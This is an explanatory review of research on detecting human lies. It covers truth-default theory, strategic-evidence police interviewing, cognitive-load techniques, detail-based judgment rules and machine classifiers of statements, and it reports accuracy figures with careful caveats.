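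Suppose nine in ten people in some setting are honest, so the odds that a speaker is honest are 9 to 1. The speaker hesitates, and hesitation is 1.2 times as likely when someone is lying. The odds fall to 7.5 to 1, so he is still 88% likely to be honest. If a photograph turns up that is 100 times as likely if he lied, the odds fall to 7.5 to 100, which is about a 7% chance that he is honest. Suppose instead that only one in five people is honest. The same hesitation lowers the speaker's chance of being honest from 20% to 17%. In both settings hesitation changes very little, so the listener's judgment depends almost entirely on how honest he expects people to be.

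Street tested the general idea in 2016 by teaching people how informative four behavioral cues were, then telling them either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. When the cues were useless, people's answers leaned toward what he had told them. When the cues were informative, what he had told them about the speakers made little or no difference. This is good evidence that people can substitute one kind of information for another. But the participants had learned exactly how reliable the cues were, which people seldom know outside the laboratory.

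Bond's experiment with incentives is harder for Street to explain. If his account is right, people with a nearly perfect clue should use it and ignore poor ones, yet they became much less accurate when they were also shown the sender's behavior. In the preprint of his article, Street replies that his account doesn't cover how people choose between several clues about the same statement, and that relying on behavior still produced impressive accuracy. The first point does limit what he claims to explain. The second is unconvincing because people who had only the behavior scored 51%, so any impressive accuracy must have come from knowing the incentives.

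### Where the theories disagree

Levine and Street agree that their theories lead to many of the same predictions about behavior, even though the theories describe very different mental processes. In Levine's theory, a person needs a trigger to judge that someone is lying, but not to keep believing them. In Street's theory, people use the same process to judge that someone is lying as to judge that someone is telling the truth.

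This matters most when people expect lies. Street predicts that they should then lean toward disbelief, and that their accuracy should rise as lies become more common, the reverse of the pattern that Park and Levine describe. He suggests adding a term to their formula to produce this reversal, but the formula already produces it when people lean toward disbelief. The suspicious police officer imagined earlier, who believes 45% of truths and catches 64% of lies, would be right about 47% of the time when one statement in ten is a lie and about 62% of the time when nine in ten are. Because the formula holds whichever way people lean, it gives little support to either theory. The disagreement is about whether people come to lean toward disbelief, and why.

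Street cites police officers as people who expect lies and so are biased toward judging statements to be lies, though the evidence for that bias is thin. He notes that making people suspicious sometimes weakens their truth bias without reversing it, but he also cites studies in which people did favor "lie" when the situation suggested lying.

Other experiments seem at first to count against a default. In some, people disbelieved statements as quickly as they believed them. In another, suspicious people made about as many "lie" judgments with a second task to occupy their minds as without one. If belief were effortless and disbelief took effort, distraction should have led them to make fewer. Truth bias also shrank when Street and Daniel Richardson let people answer "unsure", as one would expect if some of it came from guessing.

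These results are stronger evidence against an older theory by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert than against Levine's. Gilbert's theory holds that people can't understand a statement without first believing it. Levine draws on Gilbert but claims less. He can reply that anyone who has to choose between "lie", "truth" and "unsure" is already thinking about honesty, so the passive default no longer operates. That reply is fair, but it means most of the field's experiments can't count as evidence against his theory.

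Street's most serious criticism is that Levine's theory is "more descriptive than predictive". Because the list of triggers is open-ended, anything that makes someone suspect a lie can count as a trigger. If a listener becomes suspicious for no apparent reason, Levine's supporters can say that some unlisted trigger must have been present, and if a contradiction doesn't make her suspicious, they can say that it was too weak. Street thinks this makes it hard to derive predictions that could turn out wrong.

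Levine maintains that researchers have now tested all the theory's major claims and replicated the results. In the 2014 paper, he also argues that a good theory must lead to predictions nobody would otherwise have made. Many of the theory's individual claims are clearly testable. For example, a survey could have found that lying was spread evenly across the population, and Clare's unprompted participants could have written almost entirely about the speaker's honesty.

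But this only partly answers Street, because showing that a motive or a warning can make people suspicious doesn't show that suspicion always needs a trigger. Levine also says that he withheld the theory until original research supported every major claim. That was careful, but it means those results can't also count as successful predictions. And because the modules are largely independent, one could fail without much damage to the others or to the idea of a default.

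Researchers could make the central claim easier to disprove by naming the triggers and measuring their strength before an experiment begins. They would also need to observe belief without asking about it, for example by seeing whether people act on a statement or try to check it. The experiment could strengthen the reasons for doubt gradually, from a slightly odd detail to an outright contradiction. If Street is right, each person should become steadily more likely to check, whereas if Levine is right, each person should hardly check until the reasons for doubt reach some threshold, and then check much more often. The researchers would have to follow individuals through many statements, because averaging people with different thresholds would produce a smooth curve even if every one of them changed abruptly.

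## Interviews that withhold and then use evidence

A listener who already knows something about the events can compare it with what the speaker says. For example, a student who knows that the library closes at ten can doubt a story about working there until midnight without studying the speaker's face. In the experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw, this kind of knowledge raised accuracy from 57% to 75%. In Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), Levine gives the example of watching a police interview with a young man, where it helps to know whether he is a suspect, a witness or a victim, what the alleged crime was, and the basic facts about it. Levine also cites a 2001 study in which college students did little better than chance at first, but scored 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campuses.

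The judges in Blair's experiments received their facts from the researchers, who knew which ones were relevant. A detective has to find the facts and then choose carefully when to mention them, because the suspect can use them too.

### Why an interviewer would keep quiet about the evidence

Strategic use of evidence is an interview method in which the interviewer holds back known facts until the interviewee has given an account that can be compared with them. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), a doctoral thesis at Göteborg University, explains the reasoning behind the method and reports the early experiments.

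Hartwig cites research showing that many police interrogations open with the evidence, as some police manuals recommend. But a suspect who is told at the start that his footprints were at the scene knows that his story has to explain them. Guilty and innocent suspects will then both give accounts that fit the evidence, leaving the interviewer little besides their manner to judge them by. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a research summary written with training in mind, also warns that revealing too much too early often produces unreliable statements.

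If the interviewer says nothing about the evidence, a guilty suspect knows which facts could incriminate him but not which of them the police have, so he tends to leave them out of his account. If the interviewer then asks directly whether he was at the scene, he can admit it, which may give the police new information, or deny it and hope they can't prove otherwise. Guilty suspects in Hartwig's experiments tended to deny it.

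Innocent suspects tend to volunteer the same facts, because they don't see why the truth would hurt them. When Hartwig asked 82 volunteers playing suspects how they had tried to seem honest, the truth tellers most often said that they had simply told it as it happened. About 83% of them expected the interviewer to believe them, compared with 51% of the liars. Many also thought that their innocence showed, though the experiments on demeanor suggest that it usually doesn't. Their confidence is still useful to an interviewer who is holding evidence back, because it leads them to mention facts that a guilty person would hide.

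This reasoning doesn't require liars to be more nervous than honest people, so it avoids the main weakness of the leakage hypothesis.

### A mock theft, step by step

In one of Hartwig's experiments, some students stole money from a briefcase in a store. Others visited the same store on an innocent errand that made them touch the briefcase. The interviewer's evidence was that witnesses had seen the suspect in the store and that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase. Both were true of thieves and innocent visitors alike, so the interviewer couldn't tell from the evidence alone who had taken the money.

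The table shows how an interview about this theft might go if both suspects behaved as the theory predicts. The answers are invented.

| Stage | What the interviewer does | Innocent visitor | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | Asks what the suspect did that afternoon | Mentions the store and moving the briefcase | Describes a walk through town and leaves out the store |
| Specific questions | Asks which shops the suspect entered and whether the suspect touched a briefcase | Gives the same account again | Denies entering the store or touching a briefcase |
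| Vague disclosure | Mentions information that the suspect was in that part of town | Agrees | Says he may have walked past |
| Specific disclosure | Mentions the witnesses, then the fingerprints | Has already explained both | Has to dispute the evidence or change his story |

According to Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers' veracity judgments*, the interviewer lets the suspect give the free account without interruption. The interviewer then asks specific questions that rule out innocent explanations before the suspect knows he needs one. If the interviewer had opened with the fingerprints, the thief could have said he moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. Once he has denied being in the store, he can't easily say that. The questions also give an honest person who forgot to mention the store a chance to do so before anyone holds the omission against her.

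In another of Hartwig's examples, a witness has seen the suspect's car near a crime scene. Without revealing this, the interviewer asks whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, whether he used it that day and where he drove it.

Interviewers can plan how to disclose evidence with the Evidence Framing Matrix, which Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) describe in *Using large language model based AI suspects*. They can vary how strong the source sounds, from "information" to surveillance footage, and how specific the claim is, from a city to a street address. Moving gradually from weak and vague to strong and specific gives a liar several chances to deny something or change his story. The method originally withheld all the evidence until the end, and the matrix was added later.

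A thief who sticks to his denial contradicts the evidence, which researchers call a statement–evidence inconsistency, while one who adjusts his story after each disclosure contradicts himself. Liars tend to stick to their first account, so contradictions with the evidence are more common. Hartwig points out that prosecutors can use such a contradiction in court, unlike most other signs of lying. Jurors can compare the statement with the evidence themselves, but they can't check a detective's impression that the suspect looked shifty.

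### Training police to use the method

Experienced officers don't seem to arrive at this method on their own. Hartwig had 30 police officers, with an average of almost 22 years in the job, read a case file and question a mock suspect however they liked. They judged 56.7% of the suspects correctly, and did exactly as well when they watched a recording of a colleague's interview.

Hartwig then tested the timing of disclosure by itself. In recorded interviews with 58 mock suspects, the interviewer revealed the evidence either at the start or at the end, and 116 students judged who was lying. Students who saw late disclosure were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw early disclosure. Late disclosure helped more with liars than with honest suspects. Students who saw it identified 68% of the lies but only 54% of the truths. Hartwig suggests that they took a statement that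 contradicted the evidence as a sign of lying but didn't take one that agreed with it as a sign of honesty.

In the best-known test, reported in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006), 82 police trainees each questioned one of 82 mock suspects. Half of the trainees had first spent about three hours learning to find incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions about them and withhold the evidence until the end. They practiced on each other several times. The training did not cover the usual signs of lying, such as gaze or hesitation.

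Trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, and untrained interviewers 56.1%. The trained group caught 86% of the liars and believed 85% of the truth tellers, a d′ of about 2.1. The untrained group caught 55% of the liars and believed 57% of the truth tellers, a d′ of about 0.3, which is close to the average for people watching clips of strangers. Other kinds of training in lie detection typically add about four percentage points to accuracy.

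As the theory predicts, liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth tellers were equally consistent with trained and untrained interviewers. Trained interviewers, unlike untrained ones, also tended to disbelieve the suspects who contradicted the evidence most. The training changed both what interviewers asked and what they paid attention to in the answers, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

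The 85% figure comes from only 41 judgments, one per trained interviewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 93%, so the method clearly worked in this experiment, but the exact figure is uncertain.

The base rate matters even at 85% accuracy. Suppose the police question 100 people about thefts and 10 of them are thieves. Interviewers as accurate as the trained group would accuse about 22 people, of whom about 9 would be thieves. Most of the accused would be innocent, though the interviewers would do much better than an average judge of demeanor, who would be right in 12% of accusations at the same base rate.

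### Later trials

Two more recent experiments also compared trained and untrained interviewers.

| Interviewers | Number of interviews | Correct without training | Correct with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police trainees, 2006 | 82 | 56% | 85% |
| US law enforcement officers, 2016 | 59 | 43% | 65% |
| Chinese lay people, 2026 | 78 | 46% | 62% after instruction, 88% after instruction and practice |

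The US officers questioned people who had either staged a security breach or completed a harmless task. The trained officers questioned suspects systematically, held the evidence back and relied on contradictions, so a failure to follow the training can't explain why they did less well than the 2006 trainees. They outperformed untrained officers by 22 percentage points, similar to the 29-point gap in 2006. With roughly 30 officers in each group, the trained officers' 65% accuracy could be off by about 17 points either way. The result supports the claim that training helps, but it's a reason not to expect 85% accuracy from police officers in general.

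The trial by Li and colleagues is the most informative of the three about where the improvement comes from. Each interviewer had up to ten minutes to question a volunteer about a bomb left at a train station. One group had no training, a second studied the method through text and video, and a third studied it and then practiced on two simulated suspects. A large language model played these suspects, with instructions to lie until the interviewer presented strong evidence. An experimenter gave feedback after each practice interview.

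Liars contradicted the evidence an average of 4.5 times with either group of trained interviewers and 1.5 times with untrained ones. Liars and truth tellers differed in the number of contradictions by a d of 1.74 in the practice group, 1.24 in the instruction group and 0.63 in the untrained group. The better-established cues in ordinary speech and behavior have a d of about 0.3. This was a single small study, so its d values are probably too high.

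The trained interviewers were hardly better at catching liars. Each trained group caught 10 of its 13 liars, and the untrained group caught 9. Training mainly helped interviewers recognize truth tellers. The untrained group believed only 3 of 13, while the instruction group believed 6 and the practice group believed all 13. This benefit is important because an innocent suspect has a lot to lose from a wrong judgment.

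The cause of this improvement is unclear. Li and colleagues found no sign that it came from greater use of the matrix or greater reported reliance on contradictions. They suggest that practicing on liars gave people a picture of how liars behave, which the open, cooperative truth tellers plainly didn't match. An honest but guarded suspect might not benefit. The groups also differed because volunteers had to pass a comprehension test to enter either trained group but not the untrained one. The advantage of practice over instruction alone fell just short of statistical significance, and Li and colleagues describe it as not particularly robust.

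*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) pooled experiments on when to reveal the evidence. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and they did so more often when the interviewer disclosed it late or gradually rather than early. The review also found signs that smaller studies reported larger effects, as selective publication would produce, and it advises considerable caution about the size of some effects. It measured contradictions, which interviewers still have to interpret correctly.

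### Asking for answers that someone can check

An interviewer who has no evidence can still ask for information that someone could verify. Suppose an employee says he spent Tuesday at a trade fair. He can say whether he enjoyed it even if he wasn't there. If the interviewer asks which colleagues he met there and what they will say about it, an honest employee can answer easily. A liar has to name people who may contradict him or explain why nobody saw him.

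Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, tested how well an expert could detect deception by drawing out useful information. The expert conducted 33 interviews and judged every one correctly. ScienceBlog's *Experts nearly perfect in determining truth in interrogations using active question methods* also reports 97.8% accuracy for active questioning, a figure that must come from at least 45 interviews.

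Luck can't explain a perfect score over 33 interviews, but one questioner conducted them all, and the researchers chose that person for being an expert. The score doesn't show how well an ordinary detective would do, or how well the same expert would do with a different kind of lie. A more useful result is that 136 students who only watched recordings of the interviews were right 79.1% of the time. This suggests that much of the expert's success came from getting people to say revealing things, which untrained viewers could recognize.

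The pooled experiments and Hartwig's experienced officers showed that simply talking to the speaker isn't enough to judge sincerity accurately. In the six experiments of *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare showed that the choice of question matters. Well-chosen questions brought both students and experienced judges above 70%, but other questions pushed accuracy below chance.

A bad question can make honest people look worse than liars. For example, an interviewer might ask whether anyone has reason to suspect the interviewee. A conscientious innocent person may think it over and offer two or three reasons, while a guilty person says no.

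*Active Deception Detection* recommends encouraging honest admissions as well as checking facts and prompting signs of deception. A true admission settles the question, but obtaining one requires persuading a liar to stop lying, which is a different skill from recognizing a lie. Seeking admissions is also riskier, because innocent people sometimes confess under pressure.

### When a contradiction misleads

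When a statement contradicts the evidence, either one could be wrong. The evidence in the mock theft was always accurate, but real witnesses make mistakes. If a witness wrongly places an innocent person at the scene, that person will truthfully deny having been there, and the interviewer may treat the denial as proof of lying.

Suppose the police interview 100 innocent people, and 5% of them contradict accurate evidence because they have forgotten something or are embarrassed about it. If all the evidence is accurate, 5 people will contradict it. If it is wrong in 10 cases and those 10 people tell the truth, about 15 will contradict it. Errors that place someone at the scene mainly affect innocent people, since the guilty person usually was there.

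Interviewers can use the interview to test the evidence as well as the suspect. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Madfors and Oleszkiewicz argue that teaching interviewers to disclose evidence in a way that checks its reliability can make them more willing to seek clarification. Interviewers also need to distinguish contradictions from omissions. Li and colleagues counted "I can't remember exactly" as a contradiction, and defend this on the grounds that they knew who was lying. They acknowledge that counting omissions this way in practice could strengthen an interviewer's presumption of guilt.

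Innocent people may also lie to hide something else. A man who was near the scene because he was visiting a lover may lie about where he was, and the evidence will expose the lie. An interviewer who concluded from this that he committed the crime would be wrong. Most truth tellers in the experiments had no such secret, which made them easier to recognize.

Guilty suspects may guess that the interviewer is withholding evidence. In 2014 Timothy Luke, Hartwig and two colleagues reported that suspects were more forthcoming when they were aware that there might be evidence against them. A careful thief could admit visiting the store and moving the briefcase, and deny only taking the money. His statement would then match all the evidence, leaving the interviewer no contradiction to use.

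Such a suspect has still told the police that he was there, which may help the investigation. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (2022) describes an extension of the method in which the interviewer points out discrepancies without accusing the suspect, to encourage him to reveal more. An interviewer who wants information may therefore welcome a change of strategy that would spoil a test of honesty.

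A suspect who refuses to answer gives the interviewer nothing to compare with the evidence. Li and colleagues told their volunteers not to stay silent or say "no comment", but a real suspect may do either. The cases were also much simpler than most police work, with a few clear pieces of evidence chosen to suit the method. In an article also called *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues say they think laboratory methods need adapting before police use them. They drew on the experience of homicide and robbery investigators to do this. All three training experiments used mock suspects, so their accuracy rates don't show how accurately trained officers judge real ones.

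### Professed loyalty and motives

The method works best when a lie concerns something that leaves a trace, such as a visit, a payment or a phone call. Loyalty and motives leave only indirect traces. Suppose a manager says she is committed to her company, but her employer has an email from her arranging a meeting with a competitor. The employer could ask about her recent contacts in the industry and whether she has discussed other jobs, and mention the email only after she has answered.

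If the employee denies any contact, the employer has good evidence that she lied about the meeting. Her denial is weaker evidence that she is disloyal, because she might have gone out of curiosity and feared that her employer would overreact. If she mentions the meeting freely, she has been open about it but may still be planning to leave. If the employer has no relevant evidence, the method can't test her claim at all.

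Motives raise a similar problem when the facts aren't in dispute. A man who gives money to an elderly aunt may be fond of her or hoping to inherit her house, and bank records would confirm the gifts in both cases. If, for example, he denied knowing what was in her will, a lawyer's letter showing that he had asked about it could count against a claim of simple affection, though he might still be fond of her as well.

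Vrij and colleagues recommend a "devil's advocate" method for testing whether stated opinions are sincere, which needs no outside evidence. The interviewer asks people to argue for the view they claim to hold and then against it. People usually find it easier to think of reasons for what they really believe, so someone faking an opinion may argue better against it than for it.

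## Interviews that make lying harder and methods that score what is said

Like the devil's advocate method, several techniques for interviewing people about events rely on the extra mental work that lying takes. In 2006 Aldert Vrij, Ronald Fisher and two colleagues proposed making interviews harder, an approach psychologists call cognitive-load interviewing. They reasoned that a liar, already busy with the lie, would have no mental capacity left for an added burden and would begin to show signs of strain.

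### Two claims about mental effort

The proposal to make lying harder in interviews combines two claims, which *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) separates. The first is that lying usually takes more effort than telling the truth, because a liar may have to suppress the true answer, keep the false one in mind and watch whether the listener believes it. The second is that making the interview more demanding widens the difference between liars and truth tellers.

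Either claim could be wrong. A well-rehearsed lie may take hardly any effort. Even if lying is hard work, a difficult interview might burden honest people just as much, so everyone would hesitate more and the hesitation wouldn't help the interviewer tell who was lying.

Suppose a suspect says he spent Friday evening in a restaurant with a friend. The interviewer could ask him to tell the story backwards, from leaving the restaurant to arriving. People usually rehearse a false story in chronological order, so reversing it should be harder for a liar than for someone who remembers the evening. The interviewer could also give him a second task, such as remembering a string of letters while he answers.

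Interviewers can ask unexpected questions about things a liar probably hasn't prepared, such as where the kitchen door was or who finished eating first. They can also encourage longer answers, for example by first playing a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail, which shows the suspect how much to say. A truth teller usually has more to add, while a liar has to invent more or give an account with little detail.

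### Accuracy in harder interviews

In a 2008 study, Vrij, Samantha Mann and colleagues tested the reverse-order technique. Eighty mock suspects told the truth or lied about a staged event, either in the usual way or in reverse order. The reverse-order interviews contained more signs of lying. The researchers then showed some of the recordings to 55 police officers, who caught 42% of the lies in the ordinary interviews and 60% of those in the reverse-order interviews.

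This is a useful gain, but the comparison may overstate it, because the 42% of lies caught without the technique is below the average of 47.55% in Bond and DePaulo's data. Even with the technique, the officers missed two lies in five.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, pooled research on making interviews more mentally demanding, asking unexpected questions and encouraging interviewees to say more. Fourteen studies compared these techniques directly with standard interviews.

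| | Standard interviews | Cognitive techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 57% correct | 67% correct |
| Lies | 47% correct | 67% correct |
| Total | 56% correct | 71% correct |

The cognitive techniques' total accuracy of 71% can't be the average of their rates for truths and lies, which are both 67%, so the figures presumably come from partly different sets of results. Averaging the rates for truths and lies gives 67% for the cognitive techniques and 52% for standard interviews, the same 15-point advantage as in the totals.

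A more serious problem is that the 71% combines results from human judges and statistical formulas. In some experiments, people decided who was lying. In others, researchers used measurements of the interviews to find the formula that best separated liars from truth tellers. Formulas do better than people even with ordinary statements, at about 68% in Hartwig and Bond's estimate, so a detective can't tell from the combined figure how often he would be right.

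Programs can be much more accurate than people at classifying the same kind of interview. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of transcripts from interviews with unexpected questions. Lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Machine-learning programs reached 69.4% with features that researchers had chosen from theories of deception, and 77.3% with features drawn from the data.

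Levine, Pete Blair and Christopher Carpenter critically re-examined the 2017 meta-analysis in 2018. Vrij, Blank and Fisher replied that the re-analysis supported their main results. Erik Mac Giolla and Timothy Luke later addressed the problem of mixed figures with a new meta-analysis of human observers. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a later estimate of 60% accuracy for the cognitive approach, or 55% after correcting for selective publication.

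The 55% is uncertain because the correction relies on assumptions about unpublished results. But even the uncorrected 60% is well below 71%, and 55% is about what judges achieve with ordinary clips. An interviewer who uses these techniques and then trusts his own judgment should expect accuracy closer to 55% or 60% than to 71%.

### Reaction times under extra load

Accuracy in an interview also depends on factors such as the questions and the judge, so reaction times are a more direct test of whether lying takes extra effort. In one common task, a person at a computer answers simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain name is theirs, lying on some and telling the truth on others. Researchers then compare the person's average response times for lies and truths. A meta-analysis of 114 studies with 3,307 people found that lies took longer.

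Verschuere and colleagues found 21 studies, with 792 participants, in which researchers had also made such tasks harder. Twelve of the studies added a second task, and three put the questions in a foreign language. The others tired people with demanding work beforehand, deprived them of sleep, put them under stress or set a deadline.

| | Average time for truths | Average time for lies | Difference |
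|---|---|---|---|
| No extra load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Extra load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

Cognitive load slowed truthful answers by 35 milliseconds and left lies almost unchanged, so the difference in response time between them shrank by about a fifth. Only two of the 21 studies found that load reliably widened the difference, while eight found that it reliably narrowed it. On average, load narrowed the difference slightly (a standardized effect of −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to −0.02). The narrowing was clear in unpublished studies (−0.34) but almost absent from published ones (−0.02).

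Verschuere and colleagues suggest that mental load makes it harder for people to retrieve the true answer quickly. They compare telling the truth to a fast car and lying to a slow one, and point out that the fast car loses its advantage in a traffic jam. They add that a second task could give a liar something to concentrate on besides the lie. Mental arithmetic is an established way to beat a polygraph test.

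The analysis counts against the general idea that extra mental load hurts liars more than truth tellers, but it doesn't show that reverse-order interviews fail. The 21 studies measured how quickly people pressed a button, which can't capture the contradictions or omissions that may appear when a suspect describes an evening backwards. The studies also varied a great deal, and most relied on young, female students.

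A weakness of the cognitive load hypothesis is that its supporters could explain almost any result after the fact. If a second task doesn't expose liars, supporters could say it was too easy to tax them, or so hard that it overwhelmed honest people too. In *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, Neequaye (2022) reviewed how 24 publications justified the hypothesis. The publications reused the same set of reasons, but not systematically, and the reasons were often ambiguous. This makes it hard to design a severe test, one the hypothesis would probably fail if it were wrong.

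Evidence still supports the claim that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, at least for quick answers to simple questions. But lying slows these answers by less than a fifth of a second, and people's average speeds vary by more than that, so an interviewer can't do much with the difference. There is little evidence that making the interview more mentally demanding widens it. Unexpected questions and requests for longer answers don't depend on widening this difference, because they may work by changing what people say.

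### Detail, checkable detail and complications

Liars and truth tellers both try to look the interviewer in the eye and avoid fidgeting, so they differ more in how they tell a story than in how they behave. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* describes truth tellers as wanting to "tell it all" and liars as wanting to "keep it simple". Someone who lived through an event can report what they saw and heard, and when and where it happened. A liar has to invent these details, and an investigator might disprove any of them.

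Psychologists have developed systems for scoring the content of statements. One, Criteria-Based Content Analysis, uses 19 features that should be more common in true accounts. Another, the Aberdeen Report Judgement Scales, uses 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn.

The simplest score is the amount of detail. Coders count each new piece of information about people, places, actions, objects or times. Truths contained slightly more detail than lies in the 2003 meta-analysis (d = 0.30), and the difference was larger in a 2016 meta-analysis (d = 0.55). Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, cite a figure of 0.94 for experiments about alibis. They also describe detail as the only cue supported by independent preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to their methods and predictions before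 collecting the data.

If the amount of detail follows a bell curve, someone who counted it perfectly and chose the best dividing line would classify about 61% of statements correctly when d is 0.55 and 68% when d is 0.94. A detective would also need to know where to draw that line, which is difficult because a talkative liar may give more details than a quiet truth teller, and some events offer more to describe than others. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* adds that counting details usually requires a transcript. This makes the method impractical for a border officer, who has to decide on the spot.

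Checkable details may be more useful than details in general, since an investigator can follow them up. They concern things that a camera recorded, a bank card or phone documented, or an identifiable witness saw. In a set of 64 alibis that Verschuere and colleagues used, true statements averaged about 8.3 checkable details and false ones about 3.5 (d = 0.69). The liars had just acted out stealing an exam and claimed to have spent the time on campus as ordinary students.

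*The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) examined three features that a listener could count without a transcript. The examples in the table are invented.

| Feature | Example | d (positive if truth tellers show more) |
|---|---|---|
| Total details | Each person, place, time or action mentioned | 0.28 to 0.45 |
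| Complications: events that make the story less simple | "The trail was closed, so we had to go round by the road." | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Common knowledge details: things anyone could say about such an event | "It was a wedding, so people made speeches." | −0.40 to −0.46 |
| Self-handicapping strategies: excuses for not giving information | "I can't describe the room, as we were only there a minute." | −0.37 to −0.50 |

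A short sentence may contain seven details but only one complication, so complications are easier to count as the person speaks. The combination also includes signs of both lying and truth. An interviewer who hears no complications but many excuses has two reasons for doubt, whereas few details might only mean the person is quiet.

These results need independent support, because all the samples came from research that Vrij and his colleagues had published. Researchers also define complications differently. If someone driving to a holiday resort says she stopped at a town on the way, Vrij's group counts the stop as a complication. It doesn't qualify under Criteria-Based Content Analysis, because it wasn't unexpected. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025), a review that uses complications as its case study, warns that flexible coding can produce false positives. Even if the d of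 about 0.6 is correct, counting complications without error would give about 62% accuracy.

### Judging by detail alone

In 2023, Verschuere and colleagues tested whether people would detect lies better if they judged only how detailed a statement was. This rule could help even if it used no new information, because people would no longer give weight to gaze or a nervous voice, or have to combine several conflicting signs into one answer.

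In the first three of nine studies, participants read the students' alibis. Some rated how truthful each statement was, using any signs they liked, and others rated only how detailed or how checkable it was. Ratings of detail and checkability differed clearly between lies and truths, but ratings of truthfulness hardly did, even though participants could win money for accuracy. Ratings of detail also differed clearly in a fourth study, where people read interview transcripts in German. Telling participants that the purpose was to detect lies made no clear difference.

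Accuracy rates varied more than one might expect from the headline range of 59% to 79%. The table includes a replication with 549 participants, reported by Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*.

| Experiment | Using detail alone | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Written alibis, Studies 2 and 3 | 65% and 67% | 50% and 52%, using any cue |
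| Live interviews, Study 6 | 79% | No comparison group |
| Study 8 | 59% | 54%, using four cues |
| Study 9, with a fixed cutoff | 66% | 59%, using four cues |
| Replication, with a fixed cutoff | 67% | 64%, using four cues |
| Replication, without a cutoff | 62% | 64%, using four cues |

The figures for the alibis describe the accuracy of several judges' combined ratings, not one person's accuracy. The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement, from roughly 10 to 16 judges in the detail groups, before classifying it, which removes much of the luck and disagreement in individual ratings. They also sensibly chose the dividing line in one study and tested it in the other. Because both studies used the same 64 statements, the test shows that the rule works with new judges but doesn't show whether the dividing line would suit new liars.

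The live interviews are closer to practice. Four interviewers questioned 44 people and rated each account from 0 to 10 for detail, treating a score of 6 or more as truthful. They correctly classified 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. They relied on an overall impression of detail, which answers the objection that nobody can count details during a conversation. But with only 44 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy runs from about 66% to 89%, and there was no comparison group of interviewers who judged without the rule.

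In the replication, people who judged only by detail and used a cutoff again scored in the mid-60s, about ten points above the usual average. But their advantage over people who considered four cues (detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory) fell from seven points to three, and it disappeared without the cutoff. The benefit may therefore come as much from having a clear rule for turning a rating into a verdict as from ignoring other information.

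The choice of cue still matters. In Study 7, participants watched videos and rated either detail or how much the speaker looked away. Ratings of detail separated lies from truths well, while ratings of gaze barely did. Lob and colleagues then made the task harder in two of their three studies by using truth tellers who looked away and liars who kept eye contact. The misleading gaze still somewhat influenced people following the detail rule, but they remained more accurate than people judging freely.

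A liar who tells a detailed story could defeat the rule of looking for detail. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, native Arabic speakers watched either a truthful or a lying interviewee. Of those who watched the liar, 43% recognized the lie without special instructions, but only 23% did when told to look for detail. The drop may reflect this liar's skill, so it is weak evidence about liars in general. The result is still a warning for police, because liars who learn about the rule can add details.

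Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that their liars were told to lie, and that higher stakes would give people more reason to embellish. They also limit the rule to memories of past events that truth tellers are willing and able to describe. A person expressing remorse or loyalty may have few such details to give, and a traumatized or frightened witness may describe a real event in little detail.

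### Software that classifies human statements

A program can apply the same weights to every statement and doesn't tire, so it could in principle avoid some of the problems of human judges. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built such a program and compared it with people.

Researchers asked 986 participants to describe a real plan for the following weekend and then to write a convincing false one, offering £2 if a later reader believed the false plan. After quality checks, 1,536 statements remained, half true and half false. The researchers used these to train BERT, an open-source language model from Google, and tested it in each round on statements left out of that round's training. It classified 66.86% of the statements correctly.

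Each of 510 people judged one statement without help, and 46.47% were right, which is not reliably different from guessing. They called only 19% of the statements lies, even though they knew that half were. Based on the published figures, they caught about 16% of the lies and believed 77% of the truths. The program had the opposite bias, catching 81% of the lies but recognizing only 53% of the truths.

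The program did do better than the people, but it had been trained on hundreds of labeled examples of the same task, while the people had seen none. The statements were also all short written plans for a weekend, and such programs often do worse on subjects unlike those they were trained on. If 10 of every 100 plans were false, the program would flag about 8 of them along with 42 of the 90 true ones, so only about 16% of the plans it flagged would be false.

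Without special training, general-purpose AI models can judge whether someone is lying, but their judgments aren't necessarily accurate. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University news article (Higley, 2025), reports 12 experiments with more than 19,000 simulated AI judges. The researchers gave the AI different personas and asked it to judge recordings of people. In one experiment, it correctly classified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

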